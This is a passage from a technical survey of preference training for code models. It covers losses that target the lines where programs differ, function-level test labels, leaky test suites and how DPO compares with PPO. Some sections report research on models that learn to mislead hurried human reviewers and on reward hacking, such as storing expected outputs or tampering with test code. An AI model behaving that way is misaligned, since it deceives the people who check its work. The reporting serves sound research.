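In *Focused-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much the differing part matters. They took pairs of working and broken programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and removed the beginning and end that each pair shared, which left two different middles. The model then continued from the shared beginning plus one of the middles. After the correct middle, 90.0% of its programs worked, compared with 3.2% after the wrong one. The researchers favoured pairs with small differences in text and large differences in test scores, so these are clear-cut cases. Even so, the model showed little preference between the two middles when given only the shared beginning, despite extensive earlier training that included DPO.

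Focused-DPO gets its pairs from the model being trained. The model writes ten programs and a set of tests for each problem, and the method ranks them using CodeDPO's mutual scores. It treats the tests that the top program passes as correct, so it can still be wrong when the programs and tests share a mistake. It then selects pairs of programs with a large gap in score and long shared beginnings and endings. The loss doubles the weight of the part that differs and leaves out the broken program's ending.

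Debugging also produces pairs with small differences. In *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write tasks, programs and tests. When a program failed, a model revised it using the error messages, up to five times. The version that passed became the chosen answer, and a random earlier version became the rejected one. Their method, Target-DPO, compares the two line by line and penalises only the changed lines of the broken program, but rewards the whole working program. This comparison can identify several separate edits, whereas Focused-DPO treats everything between the first and last difference as one part.

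StructureCoder, Ren and colleagues' method, fixes in advance where the programs will differ. It parses a reference solution into a syntax tree, which represents the program's grammatical structure, and removes one block (an `if` statement, a loop or a function) at a time. Given the code before and after the gap, the model writes five versions of the missing block. Many code models learn this task, called fill-in-the-middle, during pretraining. StructureCoder inserts each version into the solution, runs the tests, and pairs a passing block with a failing one. In the prime-number program, for example, a block that checks for division by 2 but not by 3 would let 9 count as prime. One solution can yield several pairs, and training moves from short blocks to whole programs.

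The table shows the margin that each method uses when the programs differ in one place.

| Method | Source of the pair | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Any working and broken program | $\beta(m_w - m_l + s_w - s_l)$ |
| Focused-DPO | Similar programs by the same model | $\beta(2m_w - 2m_l + s_w)$ |
| Target-DPO | Program before and after debugging | $\beta(p + m_w + s_w - m_l)$ |
| StructureCoder | Two versions of one block | $\beta(m_w - m_l)$ |

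### Whether the narrower loss helps

All three methods remove $s_l$, the penalty on the broken program's ending. When Zhang and colleagues put it back, the score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, fell from 87.8% to 86.6%, or two problems. Ren and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the loss on the ending as well as the block. Compared with using the block alone, this lowered its LiveCodeBench score from 10.8% to 8.2% but raised its HumanEval score from 75.6% to 77.4%. Including the beginning as well changed little, as expected from the cancellation.

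Extra weight on the differing part helps only up to a point. With Focused-DPO, raising the weight from 2 to 5 reduced the HumanEval+ score to 76.8%, below the 84.1% before training.

Target-DPO made a larger difference when trained on its own pairs. CodeQwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 83.5% on HumanEval before training, 79.3% after ordinary DPO and 89.6% after Target-DPO. But much of this improvement came from imitating working programs. Across HumanEval, MBPP and the versions of both with more tests, the model averaged 77.7% before training, 80.8% after SFT on the working programs alone, and 82.2% after Target-DPO. For the base model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SFT accounted for about nine-tenths of the gain.

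Wu and colleagues also found that penalising one or two extra lines on either side of each change reduced CodeQwen's average to 76.4%, below its starting score. When they trained on only the changed lines of both programs, the model could no longer write complete programs. StructureCoder uses almost the same margin without this collapse, perhaps because its training data also include whole programs and its learning rate is a tenth as high.

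In their own comparison, Ren and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on APPS, a set of 5,000 programming problems. The table gives LiveCodeBench scores.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 10.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 7.8% | 10.8% | 17.5% |
| KTO | 9.4% | 10.8% | 16.9% |
| Focused-DPO | 9.1% | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| StructureCoder | 10.8% | 13.4% | 18.3% |

Ren and colleagues suggest that Focused-DPO improves weak models less because the programs those models write share less text, so the "differing part" covers more of each program. StructureCoder avoids this problem but needs a model that is good at fill-in-the-middle, an ability that later fine-tuning can weaken.

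### Skeletons of fast programs

A program can be slow without any single line being at fault. *SkelDPO* (Yu and Lyu, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from a list, which took 3 milliseconds with Python's built-in `set()` and 27 with nested loops. Both programs are correct, and the difference in speed comes from their overall structure.

SkelDPO takes the five fastest and five slowest working programs for each problem. It builds a skeleton of the fast programs by keeping the tokens that all five contain and replacing every other token with a placeholder. It does the same for the slow programs. Training then applies DPO to whole programs, with a weight of 0.8, and to skeletons, with a weight of 0.2. SkelDPO keeps what similar programs have in common, whereas Focused-DPO and Target-DPO isolate what separates a working program from a broken one.

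Yu and Lyu compared SkelDPO with CodeDPO on Mercury, a set of 256 LeetCode problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, SkelDPO had a pass@1 of 41.4% and an efficiency score of 29.6%, compared with 38.3% and 28.2% for CodeDPO. The efficiency score ranks each passing program's speed against reference solutions and gives failing programs zero, so dividing it by pass@1 gives the average ranking of the programs that passed. This average was 71% with SkelDPO and 74% with CodeDPO, and it was also lower with SkelDPO for two of the other four models. On this benchmark, SkelDPO's higher efficiency scores came mainly from more programs passing rather than from faster programs.

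### Testing each function separately

Text comparison shows where two programs differ, but not whether each difference is a mistake. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, test the parts of a program directly. Their method, Step-KTODER, prepares its training data in four steps:

1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrites a reference solution as several functions. The rewritten program must pass the original tests.
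2. The same model invents four to six small inputs for each function. Running the reference version of the function on these inputs gives the expected outputs.
3. The model being trained gets the problem and the functions with their bodies removed, and fills in the bodies. It does this eight times.
4. A computer runs each complete program on the original tests. It then inserts each function into the reference program, in place of the original version, and runs that function's own tests.

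The substitution matters when one function calls another. Suppose `total` calls `parse`, and the model has written `total` correctly but `parse` incorrectly. `total` would fail its tests in the model's own program because `parse` is wrong, but it passes in the reference program, where it calls a working `parse`.

The generated tests seem fairly thorough. Nechnech and colleagues made 27,958 small changes to reference functions, such as reversing a comparison, and the tests rejected 92.6% of the altered functions. But some functions have too few tests. In one problem about matching left and right shoes, the only test for a key function used an empty list, so the function passed even though the program was wrong.

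For each problem, the method keeps at most one passing and one failing program, preferably a failing one with both correct and faulty functions. Write $\ell(r, c)$ for the KTO loss on a text with log-ratio $r$ and pass/fail label $c$. The combined loss for a program with $n$ functions is

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(r, c) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i}\ell(r_i, c_i)$$

where $r$ and $c$ describe the whole program, and $r_i$ and $c_i$ describe function $i$. The sum leaves out functions without a valid test. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 1. If a program has fewer than two tested functions, the method uses only the whole-program term, because a label for a single function would mostly repeat the program's label.

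The formula determines the size of each push. For a program with four tested functions at the start of training, if the whole-program term pushes every token up or down by 4 units, the function term adds or subtracts 1 unit.

| | Token in a correct function | Token in a faulty function |
|---|---|---|
| Program passes | +5 | +3 |
| Program fails | −3 | −5 |

Correct functions in a failing program therefore still lose probability, but less than the faulty one does. The function labels have more influence when similar code appears in both a passing and a failing program for the same problem, because the whole-program pushes then cancel, leaving +2 for a correct function and −2 for a faulty one.

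### Small gains on hard problems

Nechnech and colleagues trained models that had already been extensively fine-tuned. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct. BigCodeBench Hard contains 148 difficult tasks that require calls to software libraries.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 74.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
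| DPO | 85.4% | 74.1% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Target-DPO | 85.4% | 74.6% | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| KTO | 87.8% | 74.1% | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| Step-KTODER | 87.8% | 74.6% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The LiveCodeBench gaps represent very few problems. The test used the problems added in the benchmark's fourth and fifth releases. According to the software index Ecosyste.ms, the third release had 612 problems and the fifth had 880, so the test had 268. The model therefore solved about 27 problems before training, 30 after DPO, 31 after KTO and 34 with function labels. The paper's headline improvements over KTO, 9.5% on LiveCodeBench and 11.3% on BigCodeBench Hard, amount to three and two more problems solved, respectively.

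The advantage is probably not just luck in training. Nechnech and colleagues repeated the KTO and Step-KTODER runs with three random seeds, and function labels scored higher every time on both benchmarks. Mean LiveCodeBench scores were 12.3% with function labels and 10.9% with KTO. Every run used the same test problems, though, so this doesn't show that the gain would hold on other problems. For two other models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the LiveCodeBench gain over KTO was a single problem.

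The comparison with Target-DPO is less informative because Nechnech and colleagues trained it at one-twentieth of the learning rate Wu and colleagues used for 7-billion-parameter models, and updated only a small set of added weights. For comparison, a current model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 90.52% on Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard in September 2026. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark.

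### Whether the labels find the fault

A repair experiment supports the labels' accuracy more strongly than the benchmark scores do. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that had some functions labelled correct and others labelled faulty, and replaced the ones labelled faulty with their reference versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled correct repaired 1.2%. The labels therefore usually identify the code that makes the program fail.

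Nechnech and colleagues also tried to get the labels without running the functions. They gave GPT-5.4 mini each function and its tests and asked whether the function would pass. Its answers matched the actual results for 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, so it marked nearly half of the correct functions as faulty. The training data contain about 2.5 passing functions for every failing one. If GPT-5.4 mini's error rates are the same on those data, more than half of the functions it marks as faulty are correct.

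Training on the judge's labels reduced the LiveCodeBench score from 12.7% to 11.2% and the BigCodeBench Hard score from 12.8% to 9.5%. At 9.5%, the model solved one problem fewer than it had before training. Training on function labels from real tests without the whole-program term also gave lower scores, 11.2% and 10.0% respectively.

### Passing programs with a faulty function

Some programs pass the original tests even though one of their functions fails its own. One such program calculates how many time slots a set of tasks needs, with a waiting period between tasks of the same kind. The function that computes the answer should never return fewer slots than there are tasks, but the model left out that condition. For tasks A, A and B with no waiting period, the usual formula for the repeated tasks gives two slots instead of three.

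Function labels that conflict with the program's result seem to account for most of the benefit. When Nechnech and colleagues ignored these labels, the model solved about 32 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 31 for KTO and 34 for the full method. On BigCodeBench Hard, the whole gain over KTO disappeared. They explain that when a program and all its functions pass, the function labels mainly reinforce the program label, whereas the label for a function that fails inside a passing program pushes training in the opposite direction.

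That can't be the whole explanation, because a correct function in a failing program also has a label that opposes the program's, and the reduced version still used those labels when the program also had a faulty function. A likely difference is that correct functions also appear in passing programs, where KTO already rewards them. If a passing program contains a hidden mistake, the faulty function's label may be the only evidence of it in the training data. In effect, the function tests make the original test suite more thorough. But this finding rests on a difference of two problems on each benchmark, and the repeated runs didn't include the reduced version.

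### Code that can't be tested in parts

Function labels require a program that divides into parts with clear inputs and outputs. Nechnech and colleagues started with 28,246 training problems from two collections, TACO and APPS, but only 5,018, or about 18%, remained after selection and rewriting. Many had no clear function to call. Others failed when the larger model tried to split up the solution. Among the medium-difficulty TACO problems that reached this step, only 18.8% of the rewritten solutions still passed their tests. None of the TACO problems rated hard or very hard remained.

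The method is also harder to apply to larger software. The generated tests use small inputs such as numbers, strings and lists, and compare the function's output with a known answer. A function that updates a database, or whose result depends on what other functions have already changed, needs a different kind of test. The method also requires a working reference program that each function can fit into, and in ordinary development that program often doesn't exist yet.

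A fault may also lie in how the parts work together. If one function returns a distance in metres and the next expects kilometres, each can work as written and the program can still give the wrong answer. Step-KTODER avoids some of these mismatches by fixing the functions' names and inputs in advance, but this means the larger model divides up the program and the model in training gets no practice at doing so.

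## When tests, judges and people label the wrong program as better

Function tests can expose mistakes that a problem's original tests missed. Most preference pairs don't get this second check, so a wrong program that passes the original tests can become the chosen answer.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, and the tests accept every correct program and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, 10 are correct and 9 of the other 90 pass anyway, so 9 of the 19 passing programs, or 47%, are wrong. If the model solves the problem half the time, the figure is only 9%. More generally, if a share $c$ of the programs is correct and the tests accept a share $f$ of the wrong ones (the false-pass rate), then

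$$\text{share of passing programs that are wrong} = \frac{(1-c)f}{c + (1-c)f}$$

| Correct programs | False-pass rate 4% | 10% | 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 4% | 9% | 19% |
| 10% | 26% | 47% | 68% |
| 2% | 66% | 83% | 92% |

Labels are least reliable on the hardest problems. If a model can't solve a problem at all, every program that passes the tests is wrong. Good tests would fail every attempt, so the problem would yield no pair of passing and failing programs to train on. But if the tests pass 10% of wrong programs, eight attempts have a 57% chance of yielding such a pair.

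If the tests accept every correct program, any program that fails is wrong. When a wrong program passes, it is therefore paired with another wrong program, and DPO trains the model to prefer a mistake the tests miss to one they catch. A reversed pair, with a wrong program chosen over a correct one, occurs only if the tests also reject correct programs.

### Test suites in common training sets

Programming contests rarely publish their full tests, so the large training sets rely on substitutes. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of passing programs that are wrong at 60% in APPS. For CodeContests, which DeepMind built for its AlphaCode system, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that extra tests and filtering cut the false-positive rate from 62% to 4%. But the filter removed poorly tested problems only from the validation and test data,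 so the 4% may not hold for the training problems. The 4% also excludes programs that give the right output too slowly.

He and colleagues checked the existing tests and their own set, HardTests, against official contest verdicts. They had language models write ten programs for each of 1,253 problems. The table shows the share of passing programs that were correct.

| Tests | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, easiest problems | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hardest | GPT-4o, easiest | GPT-4o, hardest |
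|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 92.6% | 10.8% | 99.5% | 57.7% |
| TACO | 96.4% | 17.8% | 99.8% | 63.3% |
| HardTests | 95.2% | 55.9% | 99.2% | 82.4% |

Labels are worse on harder problems and for the weaker model, as the formula predicts. On the hardest problems, about nine in ten of the smaller model's programs that passed the CodeContests tests were wrong.

Slow programs are a large part of the problem. In one task that He and colleagues describe, a program must add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program retraces the whole path for each node. It finishes quickly on randomly generated trees, which are shallow, but needs about 5 billion steps on a tree that forms a single chain of 100,000 nodes. To catch such programs, He and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe likely flawed solutions and write code that generates inputs to break them. They took the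 expected outputs from human-written solutions.

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested the suites on programs that people had submitted to contests. It separated problems with one right output from those that accept several.

| Tests | Wrong programs accepted, one right output | Wrong programs accepted, several right outputs | Correct programs rejected, one right output | Correct programs rejected, several right outputs |
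|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 23.7% | 22.3% | 1.0% | 15.3% |
| TACO | 16.3% | 14.5% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 24.6% | 1.7% | 13.4% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 16.0% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| CodeContests++ | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.1% | 3.6% |

HardTests is worse than TACO here at catching wrong programs. He and colleagues found a similar result for human submissions, where 79.1% of programs that passed HardTests were correct, compared with 81.5% of those that passed TACO's tests. Wrong programs written by people are less likely than those written by models to fail because they are slow, so the advantage of HardTests may depend on who or what wrote the code.

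Shi and colleagues built CodeContests++ themselves. For each wrong program that the CodeContests+ tests had accepted, they used a language model to analyse the code and search for an input that would make it fail. The 4% false-pass rate is probably an underestimate, because the evaluation seems to include the programs that these inputs were designed to break.

### Correct programs that fail

Tests can also reject correct programs. CodeContests got many of its tests by altering existing inputs, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes that some of the altered inputs break the problem's rules, such as a zero where the description specifies a positive number. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, found that only 67.1% of these generated tests were valid. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions. Shi and colleagues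 removed invalid inputs before measuring, so their table understates how often tests reject correct programs.

Some tests also accept only one of several right answers. If tasks A and B must both come before C, then ABC and BAC are both valid orders. If a test accepts only ABC, a correct program that prints BAC fails and becomes the rejected answer.

With the CodeContests error rates for problems that accept several outputs, and a model that is right half the time, random pairs of a passing and a failing program would divide as follows:

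| Chosen program | Rejected program | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 66% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 17% |
| Correct | Correct | 13% |
| Wrong | Correct | 3% |

Adding tests can make this second kind of error worse. In one case from *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, new tests caught a wrong program, but their inputs were so large that most correct solutions ran out of time. In another, the new tests rejected most of the programs labelled correct, and it was unclear whether the tests were wrong or the programs shared a bug. The paper addresses this by limiting how many known-correct programs the new tests may reject and dropping the worst tests first.

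### What stronger tests change in training

The direct comparisons of weak and strong tests all use reinforcement learning, not DPO. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the same problems with either the original CodeContests tests or their own, better tests. With the better tests, LiveCodeBench scores were higher by 0.7 percentage points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and tested it on 287 LiveCodeBench problems. The model solved 122 before training, 126 after training with CodeContests+ and 134 after training with CodeContests++. In the study by He and colleagues, the gain over TACO was about two and a half problems out of 105.

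Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran the most careful comparison and found that adding tests had almost no effect. Small models were trained on 250 MBPP problems. One group's reward was based on the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's on about a hundred extra tests per problem. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and repeated the training with five random seeds. After 400 steps, the group trained on the extra tests scored 0.2 percentage points higher on new problems, and the data ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

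The original tests rewarded many wrong programs. On the 77 problems that an earlier check had marked as weakly tested, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. Zhang audited all 2,821 such failures from the main model and found that about 48% of the programs were really wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests or invalid inputs. The harm may have been small because the models already made these mistakes before training and didn't make them more often during training. Zhang limits the conclusion to models of this size and runs of this length.

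In the earlier check, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted where training would reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. A developer could use the same check to drop problems before building preference pairs, but would need a second, stronger set of tests, at least temporarily.

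### A human study of misleading programs

People also make mistakes when they judge code, and training can exploit those mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with programmers who had limited time. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check a program. The team therefore simulated a hurried reviewer with the two simplest APPS tests for each problem, meaning the two that the most programs from the starting model passed.

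This stand-in was fairly realistic. Its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, compared with 0.63 between one person and another. The full test suite's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's judgements.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on APPS solutions and then trained it with PPO, giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two tests. Ten students with Python experience judged whether programs from before and after PPO were correct, without knowing which model had written them. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for accurate judgements. A program counted as correct if it passed all the APPS tests for its problem, 34 on average.

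The share of programs the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after PPO, although the share that were correct barely rose. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems the model got wrong both before and after PPO, the share of wrong programs they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten students made more errors on the programs written after PPO. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because they spent slightly longer on those programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

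Several changes in the code made the mistakes harder to find:

- Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, while those from the starting model typically failed the first.
- The trained model used fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students had to rely more on testing.
- It made fewer of the obvious mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

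In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the APPS tests, while the starting model's passed 58.3%. The student's own tests still accepted the worse program.

For comparison, the team trained a model with PPO on all the APPS tests. It wrote more correct programs, and the share of wrong programs that people approved rose much less. This suggests that the weak reward, not PPO itself, caused most of the problem. The study is small, and some wrong programs pass the APPS tests that defined correctness. But the same team found a similar effect in a reading comprehension experiment with 35 evaluators, where the reward models were trained on human judgements.

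### What carries over to DPO

Wen and colleagues didn't test DPO, but its preference pairs would contain the same labelling error. If a program is chosen for passing two simple tests, the pairs don't distinguish a correct solution from one that works only on simple inputs. Pairs labelled by hurried people would have the same defect. AI judges can introduce a different error, such as GPT-5.4 mini's tendency to mark correct functions as faulty.

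DPO on a fixed dataset is less likely than PPO to find new ways to pass weak tests. PPO keeps sampling programs and rewarding those that pass, so a misleading style can become more common and then improve further. DPO on a fixed dataset can only reinforce patterns already in its pairs, although the model may extend them to new problems. Repeated rounds of DPO can also find new ways to pass if the same weak tests label the new programs.

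Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO's weighting can make mislabelled pairs especially harmful. A model that has learned from other pairs what good code looks like will probably rank the better program higher even when the label is reversed, and DPO gives a large weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels.

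### Losses for doubtful labels

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* introduces a loss called DPO-PRO. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, start from an estimate $q$ of the probability that the first answer is better, for instance from several judges' votes. They then assume that the true probability may differ from $q$, and train on the least favourable value within a set range. With $m$ for the margin in favour of the first answer, the loss is

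$$-\hat p \log \sigma(m) - (1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \hat p = \begin{cases} q - \sqrt{\kappa\, q(1-q)} & \text{if } m > 0 \\ q + \sqrt{\kappa\, q(1-q)} & \text{if } m \le 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\hat p$ always stays between 0 and 1. The setting $\kappa$ controls the width of the range. The adjustment always goes against the answer that the model currently favours, which discourages confidence when the label is doubtful. The table shows the log-ratio gap that minimises the loss when beta and $\kappa$ are both 0.1.

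| Estimated preference $q$ | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 7.2 |
| 95% | 29 | 20 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

The last row applies to unit tests. A pass/fail label gives $q = 1$, so the range has zero width and DPO-PRO becomes ordinary DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with a slightly smaller number, but this treats a label from three weak tests the same as one from a hundred good ones. A developer could instead estimate $q$ for each problem. In the opening example, 53% of passing programs are correct. If a pair of wrong programs counts as a tie, $q$ would be about $0.53 + 0.47/2 = 0.76$.

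Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on chat data with randomly reversed labels and on a public-health planning task. They state that it beat the other methods at every noise level when a reward model did the scoring, but their table contradicts this. With 30% noise, its best win rate was 27.8%, compared with 28.2% for DPO and 29.1% for an earlier robust method. With 60% noise, DPO-PRO had the highest win rate at 24.1%, compared with 21.8% for DPO and 21.4% for the earlier robust method. On the planning task without added noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% of comparisons and DPO won 55.0%.

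Houliston and colleagues instead train five reward models on different parts of the data and use the spread of their scores, $u$, as the uncertainty of each answer. Their best method multiplies each implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$, where $\tau$ sets the strength of the effect. Under this formula, two equally uncertain answers get ordinary DPO with a larger beta, which limits how far the pair eventually moves but makes the first updates stronger. They nevertheless describe the method as weakening the updates on uncertain pairs.

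The test of the method on chat data used GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. Answers from the model trained with the method had an average reward of 0.10, compared with 0.00 for DPO and 0.31 for the dataset's chosen answers. The reward models agreed with only 67% of the human labels.

### Errors that repeat

Randomly reversed labels are a poor model of weak tests. If 10% of labels are reversed at random, a correct program is still preferred to a wrong one in 90% of comparisons, so more data makes the right answer clearer. But if no test contains a long chain, the slow tree program always passes. It is never paired with a fast program, because the fast program passes too. The slow program is therefore the chosen answer in every pair that includes it, and more samples only add more such pairs.

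Neither loss can correct this without outside information. Repeated votes from the same tests would all agree, so DPO-PRO would measure no uncertainty. Five reward models trained on these labels would probably all learn to favour the slow program, so their scores would agree too. The same applies when a model writes its own tests and repeats its mistake in them.

Zhang makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning. Earlier experiments found little damage when up to 15% of rewards were reversed at random, independently for each attempt. In controlled arithmetic experiments that Zhang describes, errors that always favoured the same wrong answers did more harm, and in some cases training collapsed. Zhang's own result shows that such errors don't always cause measurable harm, at least in short runs with small models.

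*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) addresses the cause by building tests from faulty programs. It groups the tests by which faulty programs they catch, then selects a set that covers different kinds of mistakes. These tests add information that no change to the loss can supply, but they can only cover mistakes similar to those in the faulty programs collected.

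### Learning the tests instead of the task

A model trained to pass tests can learn to pass them without doing the task correctly. It can write programs with hidden mistakes, store the expected outputs for known tests, or interfere with the code that runs them. Zhang cites several experiments from 2026 that study such behaviour, some in environments with deliberately planted weaknesses. When researchers tracked the exploitation of a flawed reward, it often increased during training. The gap between passing the checks and doing the task also seems to grow with the size of the task. In one study of coding agents, it widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code.

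Zhang found none of these tricks in the small MBPP models. Their wrong programs looked like real attempts to solve the problem, and in the largest group of repeated errors, all 55 programs were different. A filter for stored answers or altered tests would therefore have missed these programs, and they would have entered a preference dataset as ordinary chosen answers.

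## Preference training for code compared with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers can train on sampled and tested programs without turning them into preference pairs. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem and two pass. SFT would train only on the two that pass. DPO would pair a passing program with a failing one. Reinforcement learning would use all eight. In its simplest form, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward. If passing programs get a reward of 1 and failing ones get 0, the average is 0.25, so training raises the probability of each passing program with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of each failing one with a weight of 0.25. The updated model then writes new programs for the next round.

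Like DPO, GRPO learns from failed attempts. It gets no training signal from a problem where every attempt passes or every attempt fails, and such a problem yields no preference pairs for DPO either. DPO's practical advantage is that it can learn from failures using stored programs, including programs that other models wrote.

### PPO and DPO on contest problems

DPO did worse than PPO in an early comparison on code. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained CodeLlama models, now long surpassed, on programming-contest problems. For the APPS dataset, they ran DPO in repeated rounds, using five programs per problem and judging them by the tests. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table shows pass@5, the share of problems solved by at least one of five programs.

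| Model | APPS problems | SFT | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Introductory | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 7B | Competition | 2.8% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| 13B | Introductory | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 13B | Competition | 3.6% | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| 34B | Introductory | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| 34B | Competition | 3.9% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Repeated DPO never beat SFT, while PPO's advantage grew with model size. On the harder CodeContests problems, the 34B model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, filtered them with the public example tests and submitted ten. It solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT, 22.4% after PPO and 3.2% after repeated DPO. Ordinary DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset reduced the score to zero, and much of the model's output was meaningless code.

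Xu and colleagues blame the mismatch between the programs in the preference pairs and those the model would write itself. DPO's loss is computed only on answers in the dataset, whereas PPO samples answers outside it during training and can penalise them.

This explains the zero better than it explains the weak results of repeated DPO, which used the model's own programs. But when none of the five attempts passed, the researchers used a correct dataset solution as the chosen program. On hard problems, many pairs would then have paired a dataset solution with a model-written program, and DPO could have widened the margin by learning to tell the two sources apart.

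PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64, it cut the 34B model's introductory score from 38.6% to 18.0%, far below repeated DPO. Rescaling the training signal within each batch brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Well-tuned PPO therefore beat this version of DPO, but the comparison doesn't show that DPO fails on code in general, and Miao and colleagues' gains from on-policy pairs suggest that it doesn't.

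### Repeated rounds with new test results

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) had already used repeated rounds successfully on maths and science questions, with a likelihood term added to the DPO loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Iterative Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning*, apply a similar procedure to code, database queries and maths. In each round, both the current policy and the model from before SFT write ten answers per question, and running or checking the answers shows which are correct. The rejected answer is always one of the policy's mistakes. The chosen answer can come from three places:

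- the policy itself, if it sometimes gets the question right;
- the model from before SFT, if that model was right where the policy is wrong;
- the dataset's reference solution.

They also change the loss by multiplying each token's probability by the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely options. A small gap also affects the next few tokens. They aim for finer control where the model is uncertain. However, the loss uses logarithms, which turn the factor into an added term. If training treats the gap as a fixed number, the change affects how much each pair counts but not which of its tokens the update targets.

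The table shows pass@1 for Llama 3-8B.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 59.2% | 53.3% |
| SFT | 40.9% | 57.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 38.4% | 55.3% |
| SFT, then one round | 47.6% | 56.0% |
| SFT, then two rounds | 48.8% | 58.8% |
| SFT, then three rounds | 49.0% | 59.1% |
| SFT, then one round with three times the samples | 47.8% | 58.8% |

Most of the HumanEval gain over DPO came in the first round, so repeated rounds can't explain it. For code, one round with three times as many samples did almost as well as three rounds. Another table in the paper gives 47.0% for the third round on HumanEval, which would erase the difference. All the versions also scored well below the original model on HumanEval. SFT had lowered the model's score there by 18 points, and the new training recovered fewer than half of them, possibly helped by pairs whose chosen answers came from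 the original model.

The three rounds added an average of 1.6, 0.9 and 0.4 points across all tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that more varied questions might raise the limit on these gains. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) similarly mixes new coding problems with the old ones in each round.

Li and colleagues didn't compare their method with reinforcement learning. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that repeated DPO with automatically checked answers matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with much less computing. For code, Xu and colleagues compared the two directly and found that reinforcement learning did better, but they used older models and the mixed sources of pairs described above.

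### When imitation is enough

*Aligning with Human Coding Preferences for Improving Code Generation* (Yin, Ni and Yang, 2026) proposes a rule for choosing between SFT and DPO. SFT should be enough when a test can confirm that a solution is as good as possible, as with correctness. Developers should add DPO after SFT when a better solution might always exist, as with speed. The study first appeared in 2025 as *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*.

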